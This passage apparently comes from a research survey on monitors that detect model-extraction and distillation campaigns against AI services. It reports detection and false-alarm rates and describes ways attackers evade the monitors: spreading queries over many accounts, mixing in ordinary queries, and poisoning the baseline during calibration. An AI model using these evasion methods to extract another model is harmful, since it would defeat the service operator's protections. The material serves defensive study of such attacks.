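VarDetect treats a query as normal if it resembles the training data. This is reasonable for a road-sign classifier, because honest users send pictures of road signs, but much less useful for a chatbot, whose customers can ask about anything.

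### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

For language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a whole window of traffic with past honest traffic. A window is a batch of queries, by default 1,500, from one account or from many. The monitor converts each query to an embedding and calculates

MMD² = similarity within the window + similarity within past traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

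where each term is an average over pairs of queries. If the window and the past traffic come from the same source, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose instead that the queries in a window are mostly about one subject, with an average similarity of 0.70 among themselves, 0.50 within past traffic and 0.45 between the two. MMD² is then 0.70 + 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.30.

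The researchers compared many pairs of honest batches and set the limit at the 95th percentile of the results. They then tested 14 combinations of extraction and honest queries. The extraction queries included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia. The table gives averages over all 14 combinations.

| Share of extraction queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.3% |
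| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A 95th-percentile limit would normally produce about 5 per cent false positives. The observed rate was probably lower because each test score is an average of 20 comparisons, while the limit comes from single comparisons, which vary more.

The monitor needs large windows when extraction queries are rare. In a smaller test, where extraction queries made up 10 per cent of each window, it caught 93.6 per cent of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8 per cent of windows of 100. Liu and colleagues also ran PRADA's original method on text. It flagged 49.0 per cent of attackers and 51.6 per cent of honest users, so it did no better than chance.

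The test data probably made the traffic-window monitor's task easier than it would be on a real service. In many of the 14 combinations, the attacker's queries and the honest ones came from different public collections, so the monitor could detect the attack just by telling Wikipedia text from film reviews. The honest queries in the baseline and the test also came from the same collection, whereas honest customers' queries on a live service change from week to week.

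### Judging each query by itself

A monitor that judges each query separately can work without identifying the sender. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Holz and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the defence company Thales built such a monitor to protect intrusion detection software on power grid networks. FlowGuard learns from legitimate data how probable different inputs are, then blocks any query whose log probability density is too low.

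The researchers tested it on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, not on network traffic. Each test used 200 honest queries and 200 from either MAZE or DisGUIDE, two attacks that generate artificial images without any of the original training data.

| Monitor | Attack | Detected, one client | Detected, 100 clients | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PRADA | MAZE | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
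| PRADA | DisGUIDE | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowGuard | MAZE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17% |
| FlowGuard | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 17% |

PRADA failed when the queries came from 100 clients because each client sent only about two. FlowGuard kept the same detection rate, but it blocked about one honest query in six. If 1 per cent of queries came from attackers, only about 5 per cent of the blocked queries would be attacks. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once, and with 200 honest queries the actual false-positive rate could be from about 12 to 23 per cent.

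A stricter limit would reduce the false positives, but FlowGuard would still depend on the attacker's artificial images looking improbable. That signal is absent when an attacker sends real photographs or asks a chatbot ordinary questions.

### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Khilar's study, a single-author preprint from October 2026, is the most demanding test so far of monitors that look for groups of accounts. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treats each scrambled IP address as an account. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns, like the one in the previous section, into real weekly traffic. Each campaign had 50 colluding accounts that each sent a typical number of queries.

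The monitors turn each account's queries into a summary of its topics and compare it with traffic from the previous four weeks. They then look for accounts that depart from that baseline in the same direction, and score the most suspicious group by how tightly its queries cluster. The limit comes from the scores of past weeks. Khilar built three versions:

- The two-scale test gives more weight to accounts that depart a long way from the baseline.
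- Hollowed selection ignores the size of each account's departure and considers only its direction.
- Multi-outlier selection works like hollowed selection but scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

Khilar developed the monitors on 24 weeks of traffic and ran other monitors on the same weeks for comparison, all with limits meant to give a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Monitors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1 per cent of campaigns that sent maths problems. The traffic-window test caught 60 per cent but raised false alarms in 11.6 per cent of honest windows, because ordinary traffic kept changing. The two-scale test caught 93 per cent with 0.7 per cent false alarms.

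Results on development data tend to be too optimistic, because the researcher can adjust a method until it fits that data. Khilar therefore fixed the three versions and ran them once on 17 later weeks of data not used in their design. The table gives each version's false-alarm rate and the share of weeks in which it detected the campaign.

| | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
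| Maths problems from a public dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' queries chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

These are good results for simple campaigns, but the colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each window, whereas 50 colluders on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05 per cent. The false-alarm rates are also less certain than the number of windows suggests, because Khilar tested many overlapping groups of accounts from each week, and windows from the same week tend to give similar results. Hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 windows from the development weeks, but there were only 24 of those weeks, so the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

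When the two-scale test fired during development, at least 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts, so suspending only those accounts would have left most of them active.

### The most coordinated honest group

Honest users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem on the same evening, and a company's scripts may send almost identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will therefore flag a group every week, even without an attack.

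According to Khilar, a monitor can detect a campaign only when the colluding accounts look more unusual together than any honest group does that week. If the operator accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, the alarm threshold has to be higher than the top honest group's score in the other 99 per cent, and the monitor misses any campaign that scores below it. The threshold depends only on honest traffic, so an operator can measure it without having seen an attack.

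In a simulation with 100 accounts querying an image classifier, a single tight group of honest accounts per window reduced detection from 100 per cent to zero. Coordination in real traffic also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest pattern shared among accounts with the strongest one left after shuffling the queries between accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks.

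The extreme case is the α/π bound from the previous section, where an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α. The bound holds because the monitor cannot distinguish a week with the campaign from an honest week in which the group appears, so it must flag both equally often.

Suppose the operator allows one false alarm in 100 honest weeks, and the group appears in 20 of them. Even if the false alarm always falls in one of those 20 weeks, the monitor flags only one in 20 of them, so it can detect the campaign in at most 5 per cent of weeks. The maximum would be 20 per cent if the group appeared in five weeks out of 100, and the bound would not limit detection if it appeared in one week or fewer.

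When the campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the operator can add up evidence over time. If weekly scores are independent, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how much the scores with a campaign differ from those without one, and α is now the chance of a false alarm over the whole test. With α = 1 per cent, a D of 1 gives about five weeks and a D of 0.1 gives 46. The version of this test that Khilar ran took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. The alternative is to act on the first weekly alarm, which is faster but makes more mistakes. On the later weeks, a quarter of simulated 16-week periods without a campaign had at least one alarm.

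### Honest benchmark runs

Companies choosing a language model often run a benchmark, a standard set of questions, on several candidates. Khilar simulated honest customers who sent a benchmark of school maths problems from three or ten accounts. They triggered the two-scale test in 79 to 80 per cent of the development weeks, about as often as extraction did, and in 87 to 88 per cent of the later weeks. A benchmark covering many subjects triggered it in only 2 to 7 per cent of weeks.

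The monitor therefore detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject few other customers ask about. In development, it caught campaigns that used questions written by people in 94 per cent of weeks and those that used artificial problems in 79 per cent, although Khilar had expected it to recognise the artificial problems that distillation campaigns often use.

The false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent was measured on ordinary chat traffic, so it doesn't include these honest runs. Developers who buy access for their software probably run benchmarks much more often than people chatting with a bot. Suppose that in one year a campaign is active in 5 weeks, an honest benchmark runs in 20 others, and the remaining 27 have neither. At the later weeks' rates, the two-scale test would raise about 22 alarms, and only four would be correct.

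Khilar proposes testing doubtful cases by slowing a flagged group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether other accounts take over its work. In simulations, this revealed every campaign that reassigned its work to accounts outside the group. It also flagged 82 to 98 per cent of honest teams whose accounts shared a queue of tasks, because those accounts also took over from one another.

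### Campaigns that the monitors miss

Detection gets much harder when colluders are a small share of accounts. At shares of 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. When 50 colluders were mixed with honest accounts from throughout the year, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100 per cent when colluders made up 20 per cent of accounts to zero when they made up 0.5 per cent. The campaign's true members still scored above the limit every time, but the monitor could no longer identify them among the other accounts.

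Other evidence, such as payment details, can help by identifying some of a campaign's accounts. In Khilar's tests, starting with 30 per cent of the accounts and looking for similar ones raised the total found to between 96 and 100 per cent. Khilar tuned the limits on the test data and knew the campaign's size, so a real service would probably find fewer.

The α/π bound may also mean that no query monitor can detect forwarded customer requests. Khilar notes that these requests might still look unusual if one account mixed many people's conversations, or if the attacker forwarded only the most valuable requests.

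Campaigns can also be hard to detect because they contain many ordinary queries, but the attacker then learns less per query. Khilar trained the small language model mentioned in the previous section on what each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every monitor raised its score on school maths problems by at most 4.4 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for an easily detected campaign of the same size. This is weak evidence that avoiding detection reduces what the attacker learns, because the smaller gains amount to 18 problems or fewer out of 400. A different model that already had the skill lost nothing when half the queries were ordinary.

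A campaign that is already active while the operator collects the baseline is a more serious threat, because the monitor then learns to treat extraction as normal. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by adding extraction queries to the supposedly honest baseline traffic for the traffic-window test.

| Extraction queries in the baseline | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% extraction flagged | Windows with 10% extraction flagged |
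|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When a tenth of the baseline consists of extraction queries, the monitor flags almost every completely honest window, because those windows differ from the baseline. It flags none of the windows that contain the same mixture as the baseline.

Khilar's monitors have the same weakness. When a campaign grew gradually during the calibration weeks, detection by hollowed selection fell from 98 to 32 per cent, and the other two versions caught almost nothing. A long history offers little protection, because a limit that allows 1 per cent false alarms is the 99th percentile of past scores, and the campaign's own scores can set it once they make up more than 1 per cent of the history. In development, a baseline from before the campaign raised the two-scale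 test's detection rate from 12 to 44 per cent, but false alarms rose to 5.2 per cent because honest traffic had changed since then.

### How the false positives compare with those of energy thresholds

Monitors that read the queries are much more likely to detect extraction than energy thresholds are. When extraction queries use as much energy as honest ones, an energy threshold with a 2 per cent false-positive rate catches 2 per cent of them. At about the same false-positive rate, Khilar's monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of requests and the second is a share of weekly traffic windows.

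The effect of a false-alarm rate on honest users depends on whether it applies to single requests or to windows of requests. On a service with 10 million requests a day, FlowGuard's 17 per cent rate would block about 1.7 million honest requests. The traffic-window test would examine about 6,700 windows of 1,500 queries. At its published rate of 0.3 per cent, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day, but the operator would have 1,500 queries to investigate for each one. The energy threshold in the earlier example raised about 10,000 false alarms a day on a service of the same size.

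Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 honest accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts. The earlier rule, which acted on three energy flags, would single out about 545 accounts a day on the same service, nearly all belonging to Khmer speakers. But Khilar extrapolated the estimate of 160 from weeks with at most 469 accounts, and found no monitor that worked reliably when colluders were as rare as they would be on a service with 100,000.

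The two methods also flag different people. An energy threshold stops Khmer speakers and people who summarise long reports, while a query monitor is more likely to flag a company testing a model, a class working on the same assignment or a research team with an unusual subject. A company can usually explain a benchmark run if the operator asks, but an attacker can give the same explanation.

Query monitors also intrude more on privacy than energy meters do. A meter records only how much energy a request used, while a query monitor has to process what every customer writes, and a person investigating an alarm may have to read some of it. With the traffic-window test's 20 false alarms a day, investigators could have to read up to 30,000 queries from honest customers daily.
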